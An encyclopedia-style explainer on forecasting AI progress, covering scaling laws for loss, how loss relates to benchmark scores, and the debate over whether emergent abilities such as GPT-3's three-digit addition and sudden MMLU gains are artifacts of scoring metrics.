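# Forecasting AI benchmark scores and capability milestones: between smooth trends and single events

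## Loss, benchmark scores and milestones: three things to forecast

AI forecasting means predicting how well future AI systems will perform, and when. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a forecaster can predict the loss, which is a model's average error in predicting text; the score on a benchmark, which is a fixed test; or the date of a milestone, such as the first score above 90%. Past data are a good guide to the loss, a weaker guide to the score and often a poor guide to the date.

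### Loss and scaling laws

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the tokens in a large body of text. A lower loss is better. The loss would be 2.30 if the model always gave the correct token a probability of one tenth, 0.69 at one half, and zero at certainty.

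In 2020 a group based mostly at OpenAI showed how regularly this number falls. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss follows a power law in the number of parameters, in the amount of data and in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training. For compute, with a model of the right size for the budget, the formula is

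L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the compute and C₀ is a constant that the researchers fit to their runs. A fitted formula of this kind is a scaling law. The exponent does the work: ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89, wherever on the curve one starts. If a model has a loss of 3.00, a model trained with ten times the compute should reach about 2.67, and one with a hundred times the compute about 2.38. The gains shrink, but they shrink on schedule, and the relation held across eight orders of magnitude of compute.

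It cannot hold forever, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote that limit into the formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss due to the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can get below. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training. The group concluded from more than 400 training runs that developers should increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had instead recommended using 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens when the compute budget grows tenfold.

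Within two years the recipe drawn from the smooth curve no longer held, although the curve itself did. The constants in the 2022 formula also needed correcting. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication by the research organisation Epoch AI, traced the formula's poor fit to rounded constants and a fitting procedure that had stopped too early; its own fit puts the floor E at 1.82 instead of 1.69. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for scaling laws in very small models. They saw no law when they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, but found an accurate one with 256. They warn, though, that extrapolating the loss to much larger models compounds small errors. For a laboratory that has done careful groundwork, loss is the easiest of the three quantities to forecast.

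### From loss to scores and dates

People outside a laboratory mostly want to know whether a model can solve equations or write working code, not what its loss is. Researchers use benchmarks to measure these abilities. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset together with a metric, which a research community adopts as a shared way to compare methods. The metric is the rule that turns a system's outputs into a single number. Exact match, for instance, gives a point only for an answer identical to the correct one. A capability milestone is the first time a system passes a stated threshold, on a benchmark or in a contest.

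Suppose a laboratory plans to train a model next year with ten times the compute of its last one. It can forecast the model's loss from a scaling law fitted to its own earlier runs. To forecast the model's score on a mathematics benchmark, it also needs to know how loss relates to score, and that relation may be unknown. *AI forecasting two years in*, a review of forecasts on LessWrong, covers real questions of this type, about the best results that models would reach on two benchmarks by 30 June 2023. Forecasting when any model will first pass 90% is harder still, because the date also depends on every other laboratory's budget, plans and willingness to publish.

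A trend-like question is one that a forecaster can answer well by extending a measured series. The answer to an event-like question depends on one particular decision, discovery or accident. Most questions about loss are trend-like, but a question about a milestone can be either. If the best score on a benchmark has risen by five points a year and stands at 85%, a forecaster can extend the trend to estimate that the first 90% is about a year away. If every model so far has scored zero, there is no trend to extend.

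### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known statement of the contrast. It argues that large models' loss on a broad body of text improves predictably with the resources spent on training, and that average performance across many tasks tends to improve with it, but that nobody can say ahead of time which specific abilities a given model will have. Predictable loss encourages companies to invest, since they know roughly what general improvement their money will buy, but the consequences of releasing a model are hard to foresee because its specific abilities are unpredictable.

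Their evidence for the second half included GPT-3's sudden ability to add three-digit numbers and a family of Google models that write programs. The share of these models' programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% between 68 billion and 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in model size.

Ganguli and colleagues explained how both halves can be true by comparing them with the weather. Seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a given day, because single data points vary much more than broad averages do. Likewise, any one task is a tiny part of everything a model can output, and that part can change quickly while the whole changes slowly. The comparison is looser when it comes to how long a change lasts. A hot day passes, whereas an ability that appears at some model size will usually still be there in larger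 models of the same family, so forecasters mostly lack knowledge of the size at which it will first appear.

Suppose a benchmark has a thousand equally weighted tasks, and each goes from complete failure to complete success at a particular model size. If those sizes are well spread out, each jump raises the average score by a tenth of a percentage point, and the average looks like a smooth curve.

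Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory that yields the power law. They assumed that knowledge comes in discrete pieces, each of which a model either has or lacks, and that models learn the most frequently useful pieces first. They also assumed that the k-th piece matters for a share of text proportional to 1/k^(α+1), so a few pieces matter often and most matter rarely. The avoidable loss of a model with n pieces is then the sum of the shares of the pieces it lacks, which shrinks in proportion to n^−α. If the number of pieces a model can hold grows in proportion to its parameters, this loss is a power law in parameters, even though the model learns each piece in a jump.

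They tested the mechanism on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some of which came up far more often than others. In each subtask, a small neural network had to tell whether three particular positions in a string of zeros and ones held an odd or even number of ones. The network failed at each subtask below a rough threshold of network size or data and succeeded above it, but the average loss over all 500 followed a smooth power law.

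That result shows that the mechanism can work on data built to suit it. In real language, Michaud and colleagues found a more mixed pattern when they followed the loss on individual tokens through a family of language models from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. On some tokens the loss dropped at a single model size, but on most it improved at several. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) found supporting evidence within single training runs. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, they divided the overall loss among groups of similar examples and found sudden improvements that the average had hidden.

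Averaging over tasks gives a smooth curve only if the tasks are numerous and the model learns them at sufficiently different times, a condition that *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) sets out mathematically. If most of a benchmark's questions depend on the same underlying skill, its average score can jump when the model learns that skill, however many questions there are.

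### Four links between a loss curve and a recorded milestone

Forecasting a recorded milestone from a falling loss curve involves four steps. The forecaster has to estimate what score a given loss implies, how the benchmark's floor and ceiling affect that score, whether a laboratory will produce a result that is possible, and how the test conditions affect the model's performance. A forecast can fail at any of these steps. The eight cases below, from GPT-3's addition to a completed network-attack test, show where each step succeeded and where it failed.

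Researchers have studied the link from loss to score the most. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, it was noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or rose suddenly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called these sudden rises emergent abilities, meaning abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and so cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. On six such tasks, they also measured the loss on the correct answers and found that it was already improving at model sizes where the official scores had barely moved. This suggests that the metric hid some of the progress, but they could not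 tell from the loss at what size the scores would start to rise.

Several groups have found that two models with the same loss tend to get the same benchmark scores even if they differ in size, and the 2026 paper on small-scale experiments relies on this correspondence for models trained on the same data. The correspondence is of limited help in forecasting because it gives scores only for losses that some model has already reached, while forecasters usually want the score at a loss that no model has reached yet.

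Small differences in loss can also accompany large differences in score. To test their recipe, Hoffmann and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Given the two models' sizes and token counts, the corrected formula of Besiroglu and colleagues gives a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a difference of little more than 1%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60% and Chinchilla 67.5%.

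Benchmark scores also reveal less about capability near the bottom and top of their scale. Someone who guesses on a test with four options per question gets 25% on average, so a model can improve for a long time before its score rises above that floor. Near the top, the benchmark saturates, and the best models all score too close to the ceiling to tell apart. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a forum post, gives rough estimates of this effect using a toy model that infers a system's general capability, on an index compiled by Epoch AI, from one score on a hard mathematics test. A hypothetical score of 50% fixes the system's place on the index to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% fixes it only to within 4. The post advises readers to treat its curves with great caution, but the loss of precision near the ceiling is hardly in doubt.

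A result can also be achievable for years before anyone achieves it. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suspected the model's architecture or its training objective. Wei and colleagues recount that more scale solved the problem. Google's PaLM, a model of broadly the same design, scored above chance at 540 billion parameters and roughly eight times the compute of GPT-3. A forecaster in 2020 could not have used a scaling law to predict that Google would pay for that run. Chinchilla also depended on a developer's choice, but it didn't require more compute, since its developers needed only to divide a Gopher-sized amount differently. Few organisations can make such choices. Ganguli and colleagues cite an estimate of several million dollars for training GPT-3, against a few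 thousand for a leading image-recognition model that a graduate student had trained about ten years before.

The last link is easy to overlook because people tend to speak of a model's score as though it depended on the model alone. Anthropic claimed that a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024 scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times, got an average of 55%, and attributed the gap to differences in evaluation settings. The harness, meaning the software around a model during a test, matters a great deal when the model has to carry out tasks with tools. The computer running the test also matters. Anthropic ran one Claude model through Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with the same harness and tasks throughout, and changed only how far the test machines could exceed their set allowance of resources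 such as memory. Success rates rose as the machines were allowed to exceed it by more. A forecast that some model will "pass 90%" is incomplete unless it specifies the harness, the resources and who runs the test.

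## Three-digit addition: a sudden ability and the metric-artifact reply

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a family of eight language models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and reported that the largest could do arithmetic. Ganguli and colleagues later gave three-digit addition as their first example of an ability that appears abruptly. Every GPT-3 model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the problems right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%.

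*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested the model on 2,000 problems for each type of sum. Each three-digit addition problem used two whole numbers drawn at random from 0 to 999. The model was given a few solved examples and then the question in ordinary English, and its answer counted only if it was exactly right. A search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 addition problems, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the high score. The model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, a mistake you would expect from a system that is working the sum out.

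Accuracy fell sharply as the numbers got longer. The largest model got all of the two-digit additions right, 80% of the three-digit ones, about 25% of the four-digit ones and 9–10% of the five-digit ones. The 13-billion-parameter model got about half of the two-digit additions right and less than 10% of the longer ones. On four-digit addition, the largest model scored 25.5% with several solved examples in the prompt, 14.0% with one and 4.0% with none.

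OpenAI also tested no models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, which is where the rise occurs. That is a more than thirteenfold increase in size, while each earlier step in the family was at most about threefold. The published scores would look the same whether accuracy climbed steadily across that gap or jumped at some point inside it.

### Sharpness and unpredictability

These results fit Wei and colleagues' definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. On a graph, they write, performance stays close to random guessing until the models reach a critical scale, then rises well above chance. For GPT-3, they put that scale at 13 billion parameters for three-digit addition and subtraction, and at 175 billion for four and five digits.

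*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) separates two claims in the definition. The first is that the ability appears sharply, going from absent to present almost at once. The second is that its appearance is unpredictable, so nobody can say in advance at what scale it will happen. Either can be true without the other. A sharp rise is predictable if someone knows the formula behind it, and a gradual rise can surprise everyone if nobody measured the quantity that was rising.

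Comparisons between model families suggest that the scale at which an ability appears is hard to predict. BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, includes an arithmetic test with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3 rose above chance on this test at 13 billion parameters, but that Google's LaMDA models did so only at 68 billion parameters and with about five times the training compute. A forecast for LaMDA based on GPT-3's threshold would have been much too low. Forecasts for other models could have been too high. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance while much larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not, perhaps because of better training data or design changes.

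### How a smooth curve can produce a jump

The metric-artifact reply is that abilities look sudden because of how researchers score the outputs, while the models themselves improve smoothly. Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring could hide steady gains on long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues turned this idea into a small mathematical model with testable predictions.

They begin with a loss that falls smoothly as a power law in the number of parameters N:

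loss(N) = (N / c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is a negative one, so larger models have lower loss. The exact form is only an illustration, and any smooth fall would do. Undoing the logarithm in the loss gives p, the probability that the model assigns to the correct token:

p = exp(−loss)

As the loss falls towards zero, p rises smoothly towards 1. Suppose now that the answer to a sum is L tokens long (L stands for length here, not loss), that the model gets each token right with probability p, and that an error on one token makes an error on another no more or less likely. The chance that the whole answer is right is then p multiplied by itself L times:

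exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L

A more forgiving metric is token edit distance, the number of tokens that one would have to change, add or delete to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the model's answers have the right length, the expected distance is just the expected number of wrong tokens:

token edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

Exact match raises p to a power, whereas edit distance changes in a straight line with p. For a four-digit answer with one token per digit, the two metrics give very different impressions of the same progress:

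| Chance of each digit being right (p) | Loss per digit | All four digits right (p⁴) | Expected wrong digits, 4(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 6% | 2.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 24% | 1.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 66% | 0.4 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 89% | 0.12 |

A model that gets half of its digits right does much better than guessing, which would get one in ten, but it gets only 6% of the sums right. One more percentage point of digit accuracy adds half a point to the exact-match score near p = 0.5 and almost three points near p = 0.9. The effect is larger for longer answers, which fits the way GPT-3's accuracy fell as the numbers grew from two digits to five.

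These numbers still describe a smooth curve, though a bent one. Schaeffer and colleagues say the curve can also look like a sudden jump when there are too few large models, as in the gap between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, or too few test questions. On a test of 100 questions, a model cannot score between 0 and 1%. A model with a true accuracy of 0.5% has about a 61% chance (0.995^100) of getting every question wrong and scoring zero. Researchers would need about 600 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer. A shortage of questions explains little about the original GPT-3 result, because with 2,000 problems a model with a true accuracy of 0.5% would almost never score zero.

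Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps even without long answers. They usually give a point only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. With two options, a model whose probability for the correct one rises from 0.45 to 0.55 goes from no credit to full credit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general form. If Z is a continuous score that changes gradually with scale and τ is a fixed threshold, a benchmark that reports how often Z exceeds τ can rise steeply when Z crosses τ, even though Z itself is still changing gradually.

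### Rescoring, retesting and making jumps on purpose

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on GPT-3 first. They gave the models two solved examples and asked them to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit ones. They did not test three-digit addition, and they had access to only four of the original eight model sizes, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits stayed low and then rose sharply as the models got larger. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved with each increase in size. They then generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L implies.

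The edit-distance result is persuasive evidence that the metric caused the difference between the two graphs, because both graphs score the same outputs. It is weaker evidence that the underlying improvement is smooth. The largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest one available for testing, and four data points cannot rule out an abrupt change within that gap.

BIG-Bench allowed a broader check because its tasks use many metrics. If abilities do appear suddenly, the jumps should show up under any reasonable metric, but Schaeffer and colleagues found them concentrated in a few. They used BIG-Bench's emergence score, which divides the gap between the best and worst results in a model family by the typical change from one model size to the next. At most 5 of the 39 metrics showed possible emergence. In a list of cases that Jason Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92%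 fell under two metrics, exact match and the all-or-nothing multiple-choice rule. This concentration is informative because, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways rather than using those two metrics for nearly everything.

They suggest that chance may also have produced some of the claimed jumps. With at least 220 BIG-Bench tasks, about 40 metrics and 10 model families, there are tens of thousands of combinations to search. (The paper says about a million, but its own figures multiply to 88,000.) A search that wide would turn up a few steep curves even if nothing unusual had happened.

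LaMDA's outputs were public, so the researchers could rescore them too. They applied the Brier score to multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA seemed to show emergent abilities, and on the tasks they show, the jumps disappeared. For a question with two outcomes, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the correct outcome. In the example above, the move from 0.45 to 0.55 lowers the score from 0.30 to 0.20, which is a modest improvement rather than a leap from failure to success.

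Their last experiments created apparent jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average reconstruction error fell smoothly with size. When they instead measured the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the same networks appeared to gain the ability to reconstruct images suddenly as size increased. They got a similar effect from networks that classify handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a group correctly. These experiments show that the choice of metric can make smooth progress look like a jump, but not that it did so in any particular language model. The researchers claim that some of the emergent abilities reported in large language models are probably produced by the analysis, but they do not claim that these models cannot have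 emergent abilities.

### Objections to the reply

The formula p^L assumes that errors on different digits are independent. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" acknowledges that this is false. Some digits are harder than others, and a missed carry, for instance, affects particular columns in particular sums. Without independence, the accuracy on each digit only sets limits on the accuracy of whole answers. If each of four digits is right 90% of the time, the whole answer could be right as rarely as 60% of the time, if no answer contains more than one wrong digit, or as often as 90%, if all the errors fall in the same answers. Independence gives 66%. Exact match is still harsher than digit-by-digit scoring in almost any realistic case, but a forecaster who wants a number from the formula has to check how errors cluster.

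Treating each digit as a token is another simplification. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) notes that language models have fixed vocabularies, which split large numbers in unpredictable ways. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes some later models that represent a number such as 147 as a single token. In such models, a three-digit answer can be one token long, in which case L is 1 and errors multiplying across tokens cannot explain a jump.

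Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) make the most detailed case against the metric-artifact reply in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. They first object to the use of edit distance. The correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong, so its edit distance from the correct answer is small, although it is off by 7,000. This is a good reason not to describe such a model as nearly able to add. It is a weaker objection to the argument about smoothness, because Schaeffer and colleagues use edit distance to track how well the model predicts tokens, which they can do even if the metric is a poor measure of arithmetic.

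Berti and colleagues also object to how the retest is presented. The graph of accuracy with extra test data has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% takes up no more space than a rise from 1% to 10%. On an ordinary axis, the larger rise would still look like a jump. Berti and colleagues are right that this rise remains, and Schaeffer and colleagues' word "evaporate" is too strong. But the mathematical model predicts a steep rise under exact match, so finding one is consistent with it. A more serious complaint is that Schaeffer and colleagues say only that their mathematical model matches the data "qualitatively", with no error bounds or statistical tests. They also did not use the formula to predict the score of a held-out model, which would have tested predictability directly.

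The BIG-Bench analysis uses a debatable cutoff. According to Berti and colleagues, it counts a case as emergent only when the emergence score exceeds 100. In their example, four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, yet the emergence score is only 8.5. With a lower cutoff, the analysis might have found emergence under more metrics. However, the hand-labelled cases do not depend on the cutoff, and they show the same concentration in a few metrics. Berti and colleagues make a similar complaint about LaMDA, where changing the metric removed the jump on only three tasks.

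Their strongest objection is that performance on some tasks still jumps when the metric gives partial credit. They list modified arithmetic, questions about the periodic table, French-to-English translation, and transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, drawing largely on the appendix by Wei and colleagues. In that appendix, Wei and colleagues plotted three tasks under BLEU and ROUGE, which reward overlap between the model's text and a reference answer, and under BLEURT, which also gives partial credit. The jumps appeared under all three metrics.

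A metric that gives partial credit can still jump. BLEU multiplies the shares of matching single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues simulated BLEU and a version of ROUGE and found that both drop sharply when the error rate per token rises only from 5% to 10%. The reply therefore predicts jumps under these metrics. Their simulations do not cover BLEURT or address another finding by Wei and colleagues. On three tasks where LaMDA had to write out its answers, including modified arithmetic, the loss on the correct answers began to improve faster at about the model size where the scores began to rise sharply, and a threshold in the scoring cannot cause that change in the loss.

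Other researchers said in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that the reply was incomplete. Alex Tamkin, a research scientist at Anthropic, said that some jumps remain even with one-step predictions or continuous metrics, and later experiments on MMLU, the subject of the next case, support him. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in the losses on single examples. Some of this evidence comes from tracking one model during training, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) does. A sudden change during a training run suggests that models can learn abruptly, but it doesn't show whether there would be a jump across a series of finished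 models of increasing size.

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Havlík (2025) objects to the terms of the debate. He holds that emergence concerns how a network's many simple parts produce an ability together, whichever metric researchers choose. That may well be the better use of the word, but forecasters have nothing to extrapolate from it until somebody finds an internal measurement that changes before the score does.

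### What the reply gives a forecaster

For forecasting, whether an ability grows smoothly matters less than whether anyone could have predicted the score beforehand. In 2023, about three years after the GPT-3 results, Schaeffer and colleagues used outputs from existing models to show that an ability can grow smoothly while its scores stay flat near zero. A forecaster in early 2020 would have needed to see that growth in the probabilities that smaller models gave to the correct digits.

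OpenAI could draw such a curve. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), published five months after the GPT-3 paper, includes one for a single multiplication problem, 6 times 4. The loss on the correct answer fell smoothly as the GPT-3 models grew. The models also seemed to pass through stages. The smallest gave some probability to small numbers close to those in the question, larger ones gave more probability to multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest confidently chose 24. OpenAI therefore had this information while the small models' exact-match scores were still close to zero. But the curve is not a forecast, because it covers only one problem and was published after the GPT-3 result.

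The published addition scores show roughly how well a forecaster could have done with the formula. If accuracy equals p^L and the loss follows a power law in model size, then the negative logarithm of accuracy does too, whatever the length of the answer. If the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the largest below 6 billion, scored 1% and the 13-billion-parameter model scored 8%, extending the power law through those two points gives 39% at 175 billion parameters. A straight line through the raw scores, plotted against the logarithm of size, gives only about 20%. The formula comes closer, but the actual score was 80%, more than twice its prediction.

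The estimate also depends heavily on a handful of correct answers. The smaller model's score is given only as "under 1%", and if it got just one problem in 2,000 right, the same calculation gives 66% instead of 39%. The probabilities of the correct tokens would be far more informative than the number of correct answers, because they provide a measurement even on problems the model gets wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly conclude that continuous metrics are probably better for forecasting, and that anyone who prefers an all-or-nothing metric may need a great many test questions. OpenAI later forecast a coding score by first converting it into a smoother quantity, as the HumanEval case describes.

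An outsider in 2020 who knew only that small models scored close to zero could not have told whether the probability of a correct digit was rising or flat. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly told Quanta Magazine that the work of Schaeffer and colleagues does not explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, and that "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable". Her objection is strongest for someone who cannot see a model's probabilities. With those probabilities and a good idea of how errors cluster, a forecaster can at least estimate when exact match will start to rise.

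The all-or-nothing score still matters despite this reply. Jason Wei has argued that for abilities like arithmetic only the right answer matters, and someone who relies on a calculation would agree. The same is true of many longer tasks, where a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. Suppose a task has 100 steps that must all be right, and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.95 will complete the task 0.6% of the time. At 0.97 it will succeed 4.8% of the time, and at 0.99, 37%. A gain of four percentage points in per-step accuracy therefore turns a model that almost never finishes the task into one that finishes it more than a third of the time.

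Long tasks also magnify errors in the forecast. If a forecaster expects a probability of 0.97 per step but could be wrong by 0.01 either way, the predicted success rate on 100 steps ranges from 1.7% to 13%. The calculation also assumes that the model cannot notice and repair its own mistakes. If it can, it will succeed more often than the formula predicts, but the size of the difference can't be calculated from the probability per step.

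A curve for one family of models may not hold for the next. *Modular Arithmetic* reports that Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, answers every problem in a set of simple additions correctly, without special training in arithmetic. A forecaster who knew in 2020 exactly how digit accuracy rises with size in the GPT-3 family would still have greatly overestimated how large later models had to be to add.

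## MMLU: jumps that remain when the metric changes

An answer on MMLU is a single letter, so errors cannot compound across tokens as they do in a four-digit sum. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, many of them from practice material for real examinations. Random guessing scores 25%. Non-specialists recruited online scored 34.5%, and the researchers estimated that experts would score about 90%.

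A model taking MMLU gets up to five solved questions from the same subject, followed by a new question. Its answer is whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability. If the metric alone produces a jump in scores, the jump must come from this last, all-or-nothing step.

Early MMLU scores jumped with model size. The three smaller GPT-3 models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, and the largest scored 43.9%. The rise was bigger in DeepMind's Gopher family. Ganguli and colleagues report that every Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, while the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced Gopher, reports that the largest model beat the smaller ones in 55 of the 57 subjects, but that scores in abstract algebra and high school mathematics showed no upward trend with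 size.

Fine-tuning (further training) could also produce a good score. UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model that its developers had fine-tuned on other question-answering datasets, got 48.9% and beat the largest GPT-3, which had about 16 times as many parameters. A forecaster who assumed that a model needed 175 billion parameters to beat chance would have been badly wrong, as results in the same paper showed.

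### Knowing the answer and finding the letter

Answering a multiple-choice question by letter requires both identifying the correct answer and matching it to its letter. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) separated these skills in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* by scoring Chinchilla models on MMLU both by the letter of the correct option and by its text. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 26% by letter, about chance, but 32% by text. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68% by letter and 65% by text.

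Lieberum and colleagues also wrote a test that needs no knowledge, in which the model only has to pick the option containing a particular random token. Only the 70-billion-parameter model did better than chance. They suspect that the skill appears late because multiple-choice questions are rare in training text, not because it is hard for a neural network to learn.

Part of the jump on MMLU therefore comes from the model learning the answer format, but not all of it, because the score by text also doubles between the two sizes. A forecaster who had scored the smaller model by text would have found it seven points above chance instead of one.

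### A threshold in the loss

Parameter count is an awkward scale for finding a threshold, because a small model trained on a lot of text can outperform a larger one. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted scores against loss instead. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same model design and method of splitting text into tokens, so that the losses were comparable. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The researchers saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, about every 43 billion tokens and tested the checkpoints on 12 datasets.

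On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, all three models scored about as well as guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam set called C-Eval, a set of math word problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Checkpoints from models of different sizes fell on the same curve.

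Du and colleagues suggest that the four datasets have a threshold because they are harder than the other eight. Their results on RACE, a reading-comprehension test, support this. RACE also has multiple-choice questions with solved examples in the prompt, but its scores rose from the beginning. If finding the letter were the only obstacle on MMLU, we would expect a similar flat stretch on RACE.

They then replaced accuracy with two continuous metrics, the model's probability for the correct choice and the Brier score. On both MMLU and C-Eval, performance still beat guessing only after the loss fell below the threshold. This seriously weakens the metric-artifact reply as a full explanation of the MMLU results, because the probability of the correct choice has no cutoff that could turn a gradual rise into a sudden one.

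Wu and Lo (2024) found the same with very different models. In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, they evaluated 56 models from many developers using their own continuous variant of the Brier score. The sharp rises on MMLU and the BIG-Bench arithmetic test remained, but the curve for a set of questions in Persian became smooth.

The evidence is weaker for GSM8K. Du and colleagues did not rescore it with a continuous metric, and each answer follows several lines of written working, where one slip can make it wrong. The flat stretch on GSM8K could still come from exact-match scoring. The threshold is also based on fewer runs than the total number of models trained. The 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, stayed close to chance on all four datasets. Only checkpoints of the three main models rose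 above chance, and successive checkpoints of one model are not independent observations.

### When a better Brier score is not learning

The Brier score did improve somewhat before the loss reached 2.2, which looks like the hidden progress we would expect if the jump were an artifact of the metric. Du and colleagues argue that this improvement wasn't progress on the questions. On multiple-choice questions, the Brier score adds up the squared errors on every option, including the wrong ones. They compare two hypothetical models whose answers do not depend on the question. One always gives option A a probability of 1, and the other always gives each of the four options 0.25.

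The correct answers in MMLU are spread evenly over the four letters, so option A is right a quarter of the time. The first model then has no error. The rest of the time it is off by 1 on option A and by 1 on the correct option, which makes 2. Its average is

0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.5

The second model gets the same score on every question:

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

The Brier score halves between the two models, although both are only guessing. Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as the score for guessing and count only lower scores as improvement. By that standard, their models did not improve on MMLU until the loss fell to the threshold.

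Du and colleagues make the same point about the LaMDA results in the 2023 "Mirage" paper, where apparent jumps disappeared under the Brier score. On the four tasks they discuss, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing, so the smooth improvement among the smaller models would mean only that those models had become less confident in bad guesses. This argument assumes that the 2023 paper scaled its Brier scores in a particular way, which Du and colleagues inferred from the size of the published values. The inference is plausible, but relying on it makes the LaMDA argument weaker than the one about MMLU.

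The probability of the correct answer's text can mislead in a similar way. An earlier study found that this measure improves smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. But as training goes on, a model can assign higher probability to both right and wrong answers just because it has learned what answers to such questions look like. Du and colleagues point out that in the earlier study, the probabilities of right and wrong answers began to diverge only at the end of training.

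### Probability on the wrong options

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the wrong answer options. All three "Mirage" authors worked on this paper too, and its results show that continuous metrics offer less than they had earlier hoped.

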